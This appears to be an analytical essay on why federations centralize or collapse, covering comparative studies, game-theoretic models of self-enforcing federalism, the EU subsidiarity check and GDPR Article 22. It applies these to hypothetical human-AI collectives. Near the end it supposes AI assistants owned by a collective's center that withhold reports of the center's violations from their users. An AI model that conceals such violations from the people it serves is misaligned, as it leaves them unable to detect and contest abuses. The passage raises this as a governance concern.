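Political parties explain less than theorists expected. The political scientist William Riker argued that national parties pull power toward the center, but Switzerland and the United States centralized with comparatively local party systems. In India, parties became much less national, but power did not return to the states to the same degree. Left-wing governments centralized somewhat more often, particularly in Australia, but right-wing governments rarely gave powers back. *A tale of conflicting principals*, a 2025 article, explains centralization by the incentives legislators get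 from the people within their parties who select them as candidates.

Courts made a large difference where they had the final say, as in Australia, Canada and the United States, but Dardanelli and colleagues caution that judges rarely stray far from majority opinion. The researchers' overall explanation is that social and economic change alters what people want from each level of government, and politicians respond.

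### Safeguards changed the route

The study also tested whether constitutional design slowed centralization and found no significant support for any of its hypotheses. Australia, Switzerland and the United States, which leave residual powers (those the constitution does not list) to the member states, centralized the most. Canada, which gives those powers to the federal government, decentralized. Germany's states hold residual powers, but they seem to have protected their autonomy no better than India's states, which lack them.

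Referendums did not prevent centralization either. Switzerland can give the federal government a new power only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree, and Australia also needs a referendum to amend its constitution. Both countries still centralized heavily. Having few member states did not prevent this in Australia, nor did separating the legislature from the executive in Switzerland or the United States.

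Institutions influenced how federations centralized. Switzerland, where the highest court cannot strike down federal laws, centralized mainly through constitutional amendments. In Australia, amendments mattered much less, and the federal government relied more on its money and on favorable court rulings. In the United States, court rulings were crucial, and federal laws increasingly set frameworks for the states to fill in. Blocking one of these methods did not keep decisions with the states when the federal government could use another.

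The data do not show that safeguards are useless. A veto only stops changes that its holder opposes, and Swiss voters and cantons repeatedly approved the transfers. The scores measure all centralization, not only encroachment, so a power that voters hand over in a referendum lowers a canton's score just as much as one that the center takes against the rules. The Swiss safeguard may therefore have done its job of making the center seek consent. This explanation fits Australia less well, since much of the shift there bypassed the voters.

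### Why Canada resisted

Canada's founders wanted a strong center, so the constitution of 1867 gave the federal parliament power over money, defense and criminal law, and let it block provincial laws. Lecours and Béland (2023), in *Federalismo e políticas públicas no Canadá*, count nine policy fields that have since become more decentralized, five that have become more centralized and eight that have not changed. The provinces' own revenues also rose from less than 60 percent of their income in the early decades to 90 percent in the 1930s, because they made increasing use of their constitutional power to levy direct taxes.

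Several conditions worked together. Canada has only ten provinces, most of them large, and their economies differ enough that a rule suited to one may not suit another. Many citizens identify strongly with their province, above all in Quebec, where many see themselves as a nation. Provincial governments have powerful executives, who negotiate with the federal government almost as foreign states would. They can be stubborn because most provincial parties are separate organizations from the federal ones, so a provincial politician does not need the goodwill of party leaders in Ottawa.

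The provinces drew some of their strength from unlikely sources. Canada's appointed Senate gives them no effective voice in federal lawmaking, so they have had to deal with the federal government directly. After the Second World War, the federal government paid part of the cost of large provincial programs, which gave provincial officials expertise that later helped their governments demand more control.

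Canada also started out centralized, which left more room to decentralize than to centralize further. This cannot fully explain its path, because Germany and India began only slightly more centralized and still moved toward the center. *Dynamic De/Centralization in Canada, 1867–2010* (Lecours, 2019) describes the overall balance between Ottawa and the provinces as largely stable. Some fields did move to the center, including social welfare, a major function of modern government. Unemployment insurance became federal in 1940 and old-age pensions in 1951, both with the provinces' consent.

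### Federations under authoritarian rule

The six federations were all stable democracies. In *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2023) applied the method to five other federations that have also had authoritarian governments: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. They scored each from the start of its federal system to 2020 and added a measure of how freely the member states could choose their own institutions and leaders.

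All five became more centralized in legislation and administration. Argentina's average legislative score fell by 2.38 points and Pakistan's by only 0.36. But the trend was less steady than in the democracies. All five went through cycles, and all were less centralized in policy in 2020 than in 1970. By 2020, Pakistan's provinces had more legislative autonomy than the member states of all the other federations except Canada.

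Regime changes had the largest effect of any factor, mainly on whether the states could elect their own governments. Scores on this measure often dropped from 7 to 1 when a new regime abolished elected state institutions, then rose back to 7 when democracy returned. Day-to-day government changed much more slowly. In Pakistan, martial law abruptly moved lawmaking to the center, but the provincial bureaucracies kept working, and their role changed only gradually.

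Authoritarian rulers did not always centralize policy. Argentina's government of 1955–57 suppressed the provinces' political institutions but returned policy powers to them as part of undoing Juan Perón's interventionist rule. Ideas about the economy often mattered as much as the type of regime. Governments that wanted to direct economic development tended to centralize, while those that favored free markets tended to decentralize. Threats of secession restrained the central government in Canada but strengthened it in Nigeria and Pakistan, where they led to war.

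### What eleven federations cannot settle

Six or eleven cases are very few for testing a dozen causes that also affect one another. The researchers measured centralization systematically but judged its causes qualitatively, and they say they have "only scratched the surface" of why particular steps occurred. Other research does not settle the question either. Yimenu and Bondarenko write in *Drivers of Decentralisation Across the World* that most studies look at single cases and reach inconsistent conclusions.

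The averages also don't reflect differences in importance. Language policy counts as much as social welfare, and the step from 7 to 6 counts as much as the step from 2 to 1. The scores cover only what each state can decide by itself, so they exclude any influence it gains over federal decisions. A canton that loses control of farm policy may still help write the federal law on it.

A more serious problem for judging safeguards is the lack of a comparison group. The federations in the 2019 study were chosen because they had lasted, and all of them have some constitutional protection for their member states. Nobody can observe how the same countries would have developed without those protections. The safeguards might have slowed centralization even though they could not stop it. In Australia and Switzerland, for example, referendums were sometimes a significant obstacle to it.

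Comparing federations with unitary states, which merely delegate power, helps only a little. *The centrifugal state* (Rodriguez-Pose, 2024) reports that states around the world are increasingly passing powers down to lower levels of government, but *Party system nationalization, party centralization and legislative de/centralization in federal democracies* (2025) describes rapid centralization in federations since the second half of the twentieth century. Both can be true, since most countries are unitary and begin with nearly all power at the center. If so, a federal constitution is not the only thing that determines where decisions are made.

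### When people want the center to decide

Centralization often gives people something they want. Swiss voters approved much of their country's centralization. The French-speaking minority, which might have feared being outvoted, increasingly supported it after the Second World War. Common rules let people move between states without losing their pensions, and a poor state may be unable to pay for good services alone.

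*Federalism as Compared to What?* goes further and argues that unitary states serve their citizens better on almost every measure. It draws partly on a study of over seventy countries by the political scientist John Gerring and colleagues, which linked unitary government to better results in areas such as infant mortality, life expectancy and literacy. But Gerring's group combined unitary government with proportional representation and strong parties, so the results do not separate their effects. Countries also differ in many ways that such a comparison cannot fully control for. The study gives reason to doubt that decentralization always helps people, but it does not prove that centralization helps them.

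A stronger center can also protect individuals from their own state. Since 1982, Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms has required provinces to offer schooling in the language of their official-language minority. The study counts this as centralization because it took a choice away from the provinces, even though it gave French-speaking families in English-speaking provinces the option of schooling in French. The EU's rules for platform workers similarly give drivers rights that their national governments must respect.

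*Democratic backsliding in federal states* concludes that federalism does not protect a democracy from an authoritarian central government, except perhaps in unusual circumstances. Party ties between national and state politicians can also help authoritarian rule spread within the states. A person's agency therefore depends on which decisions move between the states and the center and whether the person can still challenge them. A centralization score does not measure either of these.

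### Which forces would act on a human-AI collective

Economic integration has the clearest counterpart in human-AI collectives. When members share data, schedules and tools, one person's exception can disrupt everyone else's work, just as one state's rules can disrupt a national market. Rising expectations would also encourage centralization. If a collective's AI gives better medical or financial advice than people can get locally, they will want it, and want it to be as good as their neighbors'. Like the Swiss voters, they could give up one decision after another for good reasons.

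Loyalty to the whole might also grow, though this is less certain. In federations it generally developed over generations, but an AI system that talks to every member daily could influence it much faster. Party politics has no obvious counterpart in human-AI collectives.

Emergencies could do more lasting damage to a person's autonomy than to a state's. American states still had their own officials and budgets after the financial crisis, and Pakistan's provinces kept their bureaucracies under martial law. People who had lost their skills by relying on AI would have no similar resources for recovering their autonomy.

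Federations also centralized less because the center depended on its members to carry out its laws, and AI might remove that dependence. Switzerland was never going to build a large federal administration, so its federal government needed the cantons to carry out federal laws, which left the cantons considerable discretion. AI systems can carry out decisions as well as make them, so a center that relied on them would need less cooperation from people and could take over administration soon after it took over making the rules.

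Individuals have a strong identity, as Canada's provinces do, but they mostly lack the other conditions that helped the provinces keep their power. They are numerous and economically dependent, and they have no government to bargain for them. They could come closer to the provinces' position by acting through unions, cities or professional associations, which have leaders, staff and money. But being large and few would not be enough to protect these groups, since Australia's six states lost far more power than Canada's more numerous provinces.

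## Why some federal bargains hold and others collapse

A federation can fail because its center is strong enough to overwhelm the member states, or because it is too weak to stop them from free-riding on each other's contributions. In *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) call these the two fundamental dilemmas of federalism. Fixing one problem makes the other worse. For example, an army large enough to defend the states is also large enough to coerce them.

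Few federations have managed this balance well. *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) judges that federalism has "not been a notably successful governmental form". It notes that Americans settled the supremacy of federal law only through a civil war, and that Czechoslovakia broke up even though its conflicts were arguably milder than those of some federations that survived.

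No outside power enforces a federal constitution, so it lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that the center and the member states each have their own reasons to keep the rules. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 2005) uses game theory to examine when they do.

### Cooperating without a center

The first question is why states would need a center at all. Suppose that each of n states can contribute 1 to a common defense every year. Each contribution produces benefits worth θ, which all n states share equally whether or not they contributed. θ is more than 1, so the group gains from every contribution. But a state gets back only θ/n from its own contribution, which is less than 1, so in any single year it does better by leaving the others to contribute.

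If the game repeats every year, the other states can respond when one fails to contribute. Suppose each state contributes until any state fails to, then stops for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Stopping for good is the harshest punishment the states have, so if it cannot keep them contributing, milder ones will not either. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much a gain next year counts compared with the same gain today.

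A state that keeps contributing gains θ − 1 every year. Over the whole future this is worth (θ − 1)/(1 − δ). A state that stops paying gets its share of the others' contributions once, which is θ(n − 1)/n, and nothing afterwards. Contributing is the better choice as long as

(θ − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ θ(n − 1)/n.

Solving for n gives the largest group that can cooperate without a center:

n* = θ(1 − δ)/(1 − δθ), when δθ is below 1.

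If θ is 1.2 and δ is 0.8, n* is 0.24/0.04, or 6. In a group of six, contributing forever and cheating once are each worth 1, so each state has just enough reason to contribute. With a seventh member, cheating is worth 1.03 and cooperation breaks down. Cheating is worth more in a larger group because a state loses less of its own benefit by not contributing.

The result is very sensitive to θ. If θ falls to 1.1, not even two states can cooperate. If it rises to 1.25, δθ reaches 1 and a group of any size can. These results are optimistic because they assume that every state immediately notices when another stops paying and joins in punishing it.

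A center can solve the problem by catching and fining states that don't pay. Since a contribution costs 1, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine is more than 1. For example, a center that catches half the cheats has to fine them more than 2. But a center with the power to collect these fines can also use it to take things for itself.

### How much a center can take

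A unit that is unhappy with the center will compare staying with leaving. Let all values be totals over the whole future. If membership yields B, life outside yields O, leaving costs c and the center takes T, the unit stays as long as B − T is at least O − c. The most the center can take without driving the unit out is therefore

T = B − O + c.

If the unit gets 10 from membership and would get 6 outside, minus 1 for leaving, it will tolerate losing up to 5. If leaving takes away 4 instead, it will tolerate losing up to 8. The table also includes a case in which membership becomes twice as valuable.

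| Value of membership | Value of life outside | Cost of leaving | Most the center can take | What the unit keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 5 |

A unit that would have had 6 if it had never joined can end up with 2 if it would lose 4 by leaving. Doubling the value of membership may not help the unit, because the center can take the entire increase. So the fact that people stay in a collective, even a very productive one, does not show that they are better off for having joined.

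A unit normally bears the loss from leaving once, while the center can take something from it every year. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, a one-time loss of 4 lets the center take only an extra 0.8 a year.

de Figueiredo uses the model to study how much power the states should give the center. More power lets the center provide more, but it can also make leaving more expensive, most obviously when the center has an army. The states should stop adding power once the extra benefit no longer makes up for their weaker position. Not all units are in the same position, either. A center that knew each unit's alternatives could take the most from those with the worst ones. The rules on secession, and the ways members get locked in, are a separate matter, but any cost of leaving gives the center more room.

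### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

These limits apply to a unit that can only stay or leave on its own. Units that act together can do much better, because the center also has something to lose.

Suppose a center provides defense more efficiently than the states could, so that θ is 1.5, and leaving is free. A state needs at least 67 percent of its contribution spent on common benefits, since 0.67 times 1.5 is about 1. The center could keep a whole year's contributions for itself, but then all the states would leave. With δ at 0.8, it prefers a steady income if it can keep at least 20 percent every year. Any arrangement that spends between 67 and 80 percent on the states can therefore last. (At the earlier value of 1.2, the states would need 83 percent and no arrangement would last. A center has to be better at the job than its members.)

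The states would like 80 percent, and they can get it if they all agree beforehand to treat 79 percent as a violation. Without that agreement, the center can spend 70 percent, and each state may put up with it because it does not know what the others will do. A written constitution can supply the agreement. Game theorists call this a focal point, something people can coordinate on because everyone expects everyone else to use it.

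Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applies similar reasoning to citizens and their government. In an invented example, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups and takes 3 from each. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups take part. If both resist, each gets its 3 back and loses only 1 in total, but a group that resists alone loses 4. Each group will therefore resist only if it expects the other to, so both may do nothing even though both would gain by resisting together.

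The ruler can also divide them by taking 3 from one group and giving 1 of that to the other. The second group profits from the violation, so it has a selfish reason to object only if it thinks that it could be next and that the first group would then help it. It is more likely to have this reason if the constitution protects both groups with the same rule, because an attack on one group then weakens the other's protection.

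A clause that reserves schools to the states helps them notice a federal takeover, but it cannot make them oppose it. Filippov and colleagues stress that constitutional clauses cannot guarantee their own enforcement and become "parchment barriers" unless politicians benefit from upholding them. They therefore look beyond the usual federal clauses to party systems and local elections, which affect what politicians want. Their argument is consistent with the finding that constitutional design did not significantly slow centralization in the six democracies that Dardanelli and colleagues studied.

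*Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) adds that a lasting constitution must lower the stakes of politics. People have less reason to break the rules to win an election or a vote when losing would not hurt them badly. The paper reports that most national constitutions last less than two decades.

The theory is harder to refute than to illustrate, because it allows both a generous center and a greedy one to be stable, and a historian can therefore fit it to many outcomes after the fact. The cases below are useful mainly for checking whether the mechanisms it describes operated.

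### The American confederation

The standard example of a central government that was too weak is the United States under the Articles of Confederation, which were in force from 1781 until the current constitution replaced them. Congress could ask the states for money but had no way to collect it. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how the drafters relied on the states' public spirit. The Revolutionary War tested that spirit severely, and many states did not pay.

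In 1785 Congress requested $3 million from the states, four times the previous year's amount. A history textbook from Macmillan reports that New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty, 2009) quotes Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who complained that the likely failure of other states to pay was "the pretext for non-compliance with every State". The model predicts that cooperation will end this way, with each state withholding payment because it expects the others to.

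Poverty could partly explain why the states didn't contribute more. New Jersey and Connecticut were already taxing their farmers heavily to pay off state debts. But *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty 1999), a study of the states' response to an uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts, found that the states had enough resources to fund a national army. They all stood to benefit from one, but each had an incentive to hold back its own money.

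In February 1781, Congress sought its own income by asking for the power to charge a 5 percent duty on imports. Changing the Articles required every state's consent, and Rhode Island refused. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), the request finally failed in December 1782. Congress tried again in April 1783, also without success. The unanimity rule protected each state from the others, but it also prevented them from fixing the union's weaknesses.

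States contributed sizeable sums, even though the simple free-riding model predicts that none would have paid anything. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, calls this a fundamental mystery. A plausible explanation is that some spending particularly benefited the state that paid for it, for example by funding troops on its own frontier. That state would get back much more than an equal share of its contribution.

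The Constitution of 1787 largely avoided the problem by letting the federal government tax and govern citizens directly instead of waiting for the states to act on its requests.

The new federal government had more power, and the states needed a way to limit it. Mittal and Weingast argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. On that issue, politicians kept the numbers of free and slave states equal, which gave the South a veto in the Senate. Weingast explains in his *American Civil War Project* that this "balance rule" assured Southerners that the federal government would not attack slavery, and that most Northern politicians therefore saw little point in trying. Compromises in 1820 and 1850 extended the rule to new territories. When politicians failed to extend it again in 1860–61, the union broke apart.

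The balance rule met the theory's criteria for a good rule. It was simple, everyone could see whether it still held, and the states it protected were ready to act together if it failed. It also helped keep millions of people enslaved, and they had no part in the bargain. A self-enforcing agreement serves those with the power to enforce it, and it can be stable because it leaves others out.

### Russia after the Soviet Union

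In the 1990s, many Russian regions withheld taxes or passed laws that contradicted federal ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues see strong parallels with the United States under the Articles of Confederation. President Boris Yeltsin's government responded by bargaining with regions separately. It signed a treaty with Tatarstan in 1994 and eventually signed treaties with more than forty regions.

These treaties kept some restless regions in the federation, but they probably made joint resistance harder. Each region had its own terms, so a governor who saw Moscow break its promises to Tatarstan had little reason to think his own rights had been violated. When Vladimir Putin began to recentralize in 2000, the governors mounted no effective common defense. He removed them from the upper house of parliament, and after 2004 he nominated governors himself instead of letting voters elect them directly.

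de Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that when a center like this becomes too strong, it takes more and more, until the regions no longer benefit from taking part. Russia has nevertheless stayed together. The cost of leaving may explain why. Chechnya declared independence in 1991 and fought off the Russian army between 1994 and 1996, but Moscow took it back in a second war that destroyed much of its capital. Other regions could see what secession would cost. A federation can therefore hold after the bargain that justified it has gone.

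### Ethnic federations with a dominant region

In the models so far, the units are about equally strong, but many federations that collapsed had one unit much larger than the rest. Hale's *Divided We Stand* compares ethnic federations, in which at least one region is deliberately associated with an ethnic group. It covers all those he could identify between the Second World War and 2004, except small island states. He counted a region as a "core ethnic region" if it had more than half the country's population, or if its share was at least 20 percentage points larger than the next region's. Serbia qualified, with 42 percent of Yugoslavia's population to Croatia's 20.

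| | Collapsed | Survived as a state |
|---|---|---|
| With a core ethnic region | 7 | 7 |
| Without a core ethnic region | 0 | 13 |

Hale counts a federation as collapsed if its government lost control of more than half of its ethnic minority regions for at least a year, or if a civil war suspended normal government for as long. The seven that collapsed were the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia, Pakistan in 1971, Nigeria's First Republic, and two short-lived unions involving Senegal.

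He gives three reasons why a core region is dangerous. Its government can rival the central government, because it already speaks for a large part of the population. Smaller regions trust the center's promises less, because the core region may be able to force the center to break them. And people in the core region can easily imagine it as a separate country, because it already has borders and a government.

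In the Soviet Union, the Russian republic had more than half the population. Its leaders challenged Soviet authority on its territory, then joined two other republics in declaring that the union no longer existed. Czechoslovakia broke up peacefully after the Czech and Slovak governments could not agree on economic reform, even though majorities of both Czechs and Slovaks wanted to keep the federation.

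Nigeria is a useful comparison because it tried both a federation of a few large regions and one of many smaller states. At independence in 1960, its Northern Region had about 55 percent of the population. Leaders of the Igbo minority feared domination, and their region's attempt to secede led to a three-year civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The government divided the country's four regions into twelve states in 1967, on the eve of the war, and created more later. Military coups ended two later republics, but the country has not had another war of that kind.

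If collapse were unrelated to core regions, the chance that all seven collapses would fall in that group would be about one in 260. That figure overstates the evidence because the cases are not independent. Nigeria appears four times, and the end of communist rule affected three of the seven collapses. The result also depends on how an ethnic federation is defined. Hale counts the Soviet Union as one only from 1990, when it held competitive regional elections, so its decades of stability under the Communist Party are excluded. *Federalism in Eastern Europe* (Hughes, 2017) treats the long survival of the communist federations as a puzzle, alongside their breakup.

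Later events have weakened the pattern somewhat. Hale noted in 2004 that no ethnic federation with a core region had come close to lasting twenty years. Belgium, Bosnia and Tanzania have now each lasted about three decades. But Serbia and Montenegro, which he considered fragile, separated in 2006. Survival is also a low standard for a state to meet, since the central government of Ethiopia, which has no core region, survived the war over Tigray that began in 2020, but the war killed an enormous number of people.

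Anderson (2014) finds in *Ethnofederalism* that ethnic federations have succeeded more often than not since 1945. Elaborate arrangements for sharing power among groups may explain how Belgium and Tanzania have held together despite each having a core region.

### When the units are people

No single person could rival the center of a large collective as Serbia or the Russian republic rivaled the center of its federation, so this kind of collapse is unlikely. A large employer or a government inside the collective might come closer. But because each person has so little power, resisting the center is also difficult. Hale argues that dividing a dominant group among many regions makes a federation safer partly because those regions find it hard to act together, and a million separate individuals would find it much harder. The greater danger for them is the other dilemma, a center that overwhelms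 its members.

The American states of the 1780s could withhold money from Congress because it had to act through them. An AI system that assigns work, sets pay or gives advice deals with each person directly, much as the federal government did after 1787. It can also watch everyone closely, so it can deter free-riding with small penalties. Both abilities make the system more effective, but they also remove much of its members' leverage.

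Free-riding returns when the members try to supervise the center. If one user spends a weekend documenting that an AI scheduler has broken its own rules, every user benefits from that one person's work. In the model, even a million people can cooperate if δθ is at least 1. But all of them would have to notice when one person stopped contributing and be willing to give up the whole arrangement in response, which is hardly realistic.

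Joint resistance also requires that everyone can see violations. Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, models a federation in which each government chooses how fully to obey the constitution. If they can all observe one another's actions, full compliance can last. But results also depend on chance, including bad weather and technical glitches. When governments see only the results, they cannot reliably tell cheating from bad luck, so they again have an incentive to cheat.

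AI systems can make violations much harder to see by treating each person differently. If a federal government took over the schools in one state, people in the other states would read about it in the news. If an assistant stopped showing one person certain jobs, that person might never know, and a neighbor who still saw those jobs would have no reason to complain. When Uber stopped taking a fixed share of each fare, London's drivers could no longer check their pay against a common rule. One driver's experience was then a poor guide to anyone else's, as with Russia's separate treaties.

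Small steps cause a related problem. Suppose each member loses 1 by resisting and 0.5 each time the center takes a little more power. No single step is worth resisting, but after ten steps each member has lost 5. Most of the changes that centralized federations were also small, but they usually left a public record, such as a law, a court ruling or a referendum. An AI system's behavior can change through an update that few people notice, and those who do notice may disagree about whether the change matters.

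A collective could make violations easier to spot by requiring the center to apply the same published rule to everyone, and by measuring changes against a fixed starting point instead of the previous month. But people often want a system to treat them individually, as when it adapts lessons to a student or a treatment to a patient. A common rule therefore makes most sense for the terms of membership, such as pay, penalties and access to records, where members gain more from being able to compare terms than from having them tailored.

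### Cheaper monitoring and organizing

AI agents could also help the members by taking over the slow work behind the audit of Uber's pricing. They could request the records of thousands of drivers, match them and look for patterns that no individual could see. A driver would then learn whether a bad month was bad luck or part of a general pay cut, which in Bednar's terms would make actions visible again.

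Organizing could become easier too. In the example of the two groups, the main obstacle is the risk of resisting alone. Members could reduce that risk with conditional pledges, such as a promise to stop work only if 10,000 others promise the same. Unions already hold strike votes for much the same reason, but personal AI assistants could arrange such pledges quickly among people who had never met, and could explain to each person what the center had changed.

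How much this would help depends on who controls the tools and the data. The center starts with the complete records, while the members have only what it must disclose or what they collect themselves. The center could use its own AI to identify organizers early and offer them better terms, as the ruler in Weingast's problem can buy off one of the groups. If the center also owned the members' assistants, those assistants might not report its violations at all.

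Even members who notice a violation and agree to resist need something to withhold. Uber drivers can deprive the company of fares by logging off together, but only while it needs human drivers. If AI systems could do the members' work, the center could carry on without them.

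## Reserved powers: decisions the whole may not take

Members who have little to withhold from the center can still try to keep some matters outside its authority from the start. A reserved power is one that the rules assign to the members alone, and federal constitutions have long contained such powers. European law now gives individuals something that looks similar by requiring a human to make certain decisions about them.

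### Three ways to fence off a matter

A constitution can list what a central authority may do. The US Constitution, for example, lists the powers of Congress, such as coining money and regulating trade among the states. Congress has to justify its actions by a power on the list, and the states don't have to prove that a matter is theirs.

A list can fail when one broad item swallows the rest. In 1941 Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, grew more wheat than a federal quota allowed and said the extra was for use on his own farm. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). It reasoned that if many farmers grew their own wheat, they would buy less and affect prices across the country, so Congress's power over interstate trade covered wheat that never left the farm.

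A constitution can also specify who holds the residual powers, meaning those it does not list. This matters most for things the drafters could not foresee. Neither the American nor the Canadian constitution mentions aircraft, and the two countries assign unlisted matters to opposite levels of government, yet aviation became a federal matter in both. That fits the weak record of residual powers in the six democracies that Dardanelli and colleagues studied.

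Subsidiarity lets the center act only after it shows that the units cannot do the job well enough themselves. Unlike a reserved power, it doesn't permanently assign a matter to either level, so it suits matters that both levels share, where a fixed list would be too rigid.

All three could be written into the rules of a human-AI collective. Suppose a housing cooperative gives an AI assistant authority over repairs, bookings and bills, and leaves everything else to the residents. The assistant then has no say over who keeps a dog. But dogs scratch floors, which then need repairs. If the residents accept this as a reason to let the assistant decide about dogs, the power over repairs starts to cover pets, much as the power over trade came to cover Filburn's wheat. Under subsidiarity, whoever wanted the assistant to decide would have to show that the residents could not manage the problem themselves.

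### The European Union's subsidiarity check

The European Union applies subsidiarity through a procedure with deadlines and thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*, the principle applies wherever the EU shares authority with its member states. The Commission, which proposes most EU laws, sends each draft to the national parliaments. Any parliament or chamber then has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why it thinks the draft breaches subsidiarity.

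Under the protocol published by EUR-Lex, each of the 27 parliaments has two votes, with one for each chamber if it has two chambers. The next step depends on how many of the 54 votes the objectors hold.

| Objecting votes | Votes needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter, for certain proposals on security and justice | 14 | The proposer must review the draft |
| One third, for other proposals | 18 | The proposer must review the draft |
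| A majority | 28 | The Commission must review the draft; if it keeps it, the EU's lawmakers can reject it on subsidiarity grounds alone |

Reaching a quarter or a third is called a yellow card. EU Monitor's *Yellow card (subsidiary control mechanism)* calls the higher level an orange card. A yellow card does not block the draft. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that the institution that wrote the draft may keep, change or withdraw it, as long as it gives reasons. That institution is usually the Commission, so it judges objections to its own proposal.

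Even a yellow card is hard to get. Outside security and justice, at least nine countries must object to the same draft within eight weeks, and each parliament has to spend time on an objection that achieves nothing unless others object too. The European Parliament (2025) counted 577 subsidiarity checks and reasoned opinions since the system began in 2009, but only three yellow cards and no orange card.

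### What became of the three yellow cards

The EU had 28 members, and hence 56 votes, when the parliaments objected to the European prosecutor and the posted workers proposal.

| Proposal | Objecting votes | Votes needed | Commission's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to strike, 2012 | 19 of 54 | 18 | Withdrew it | No law |
| European prosecutor, 2013 | 18 of 56 | 14 | Kept it | Twenty countries went ahead in 2017 |
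| Posted workers, 2016 | 22 of 56 | 19 | Kept it | Law for all members in 2018 |

The proposal on the right to strike dealt with conflicts between industrial action and companies' freedom to do business across borders. Trade unions feared that it would weaken strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, denying that it breached subsidiarity and citing a lack of support among governments and in the European Parliament.

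The European prosecutor investigates fraud against the EU budget. The Commission kept its proposal for the office, arguing that national authorities did not pursue such fraud consistently. The posted workers proposal aimed to apply local pay rules to workers whom a firm sends temporarily to another EU country. Most of the objecting parliaments were in central and eastern Europe, where firms competed partly on lower wages. The Commission replied that rules on workers who cross borders are by nature a matter for the EU. Hungary and Poland challenged the resulting law in court and lost.

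The outcomes match the voting rules in the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws. The strike proposal needed every government's consent, and it failed. The prosecutor proposal also needed unanimous consent, and when some governments refused, the others used a procedure that let them go ahead without them. The posted workers law needed only a qualified majority, and it passed despite drawing the most objections. Three cases prove little, but they suggest that a subsidiarity objection works mainly when the objectors also have a veto elsewhere.

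Courts have not made up for this. Wyatt (2006), in *Could a “Yellow Card” for National Parliaments Strengthen … Policing of Subsidiarity?*, found that subsidiarity had not been an effective brake on the EU's institutions and that the court's scrutiny had been "undemanding". He was writing before the yellow card existed. It may since have discouraged some Commission proposals, which would not show up in a count of yellow cards.

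A collective could copy the procedure by requiring its operators to announce, eight weeks ahead, that an AI system will take over a decision. But in a collective of a million members, 333,334 would have to object to reach a third, and ordinary members lack the staff that national parliaments employ to read drafts. A small elected panel with the power to demand a review would probably work better than a threshold of individual objections, especially if someone other than the operators carried out the review.

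### A right not to be judged by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions, such as refusing someone a loan, that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that affect a person legally or in a similarly serious way. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions. A company may automate such a decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own account and contest the decision.

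The exceptions make Article 22 much weaker than a federal reserved power. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that state officials cannot make an unconstitutional federal intrusion lawful by consenting to it, because the division of powers exists to protect citizens, not officials. Article 22, by contrast, lets the protected person waive the protection by consenting. The GDPR requires that consent be freely given, but a person who needs the loan or the job will find it hard to refuse.

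The main court case on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked the company how it had calculated the score. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. If only the bank had made a decision, Article 22 might not apply to SCHUFA.

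In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit score counts as the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that this depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges also worried about a gap in protection, which Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* describes. If the score were only preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

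The ruling also settled whether people must object before the article protects them. The article refers to a "right" not to be subject to automated decisions, which could mean that they must. According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court instead read it as a prohibition in principle that applies without anyone invoking it. That reading also protects people who never learn that a decision about them was automated.

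For human-AI collectives, the judgment is most useful where it holds that the last person in the chain does not always make the decision. But the test depends on how the recipient behaves, so the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and advice when another does, and a company that only produces scores may not know which. A lender could also add a few more criteria or a staff member to the process and argue that it no longer draws strongly on the score.

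### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. These conditions would be almost the same as the current exceptions, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the decision.

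This addition would reverse the burden of proof. If "necessary" means that no human alternative would work, the company has to justify replacing people. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could make the decision would no longer count against automating it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

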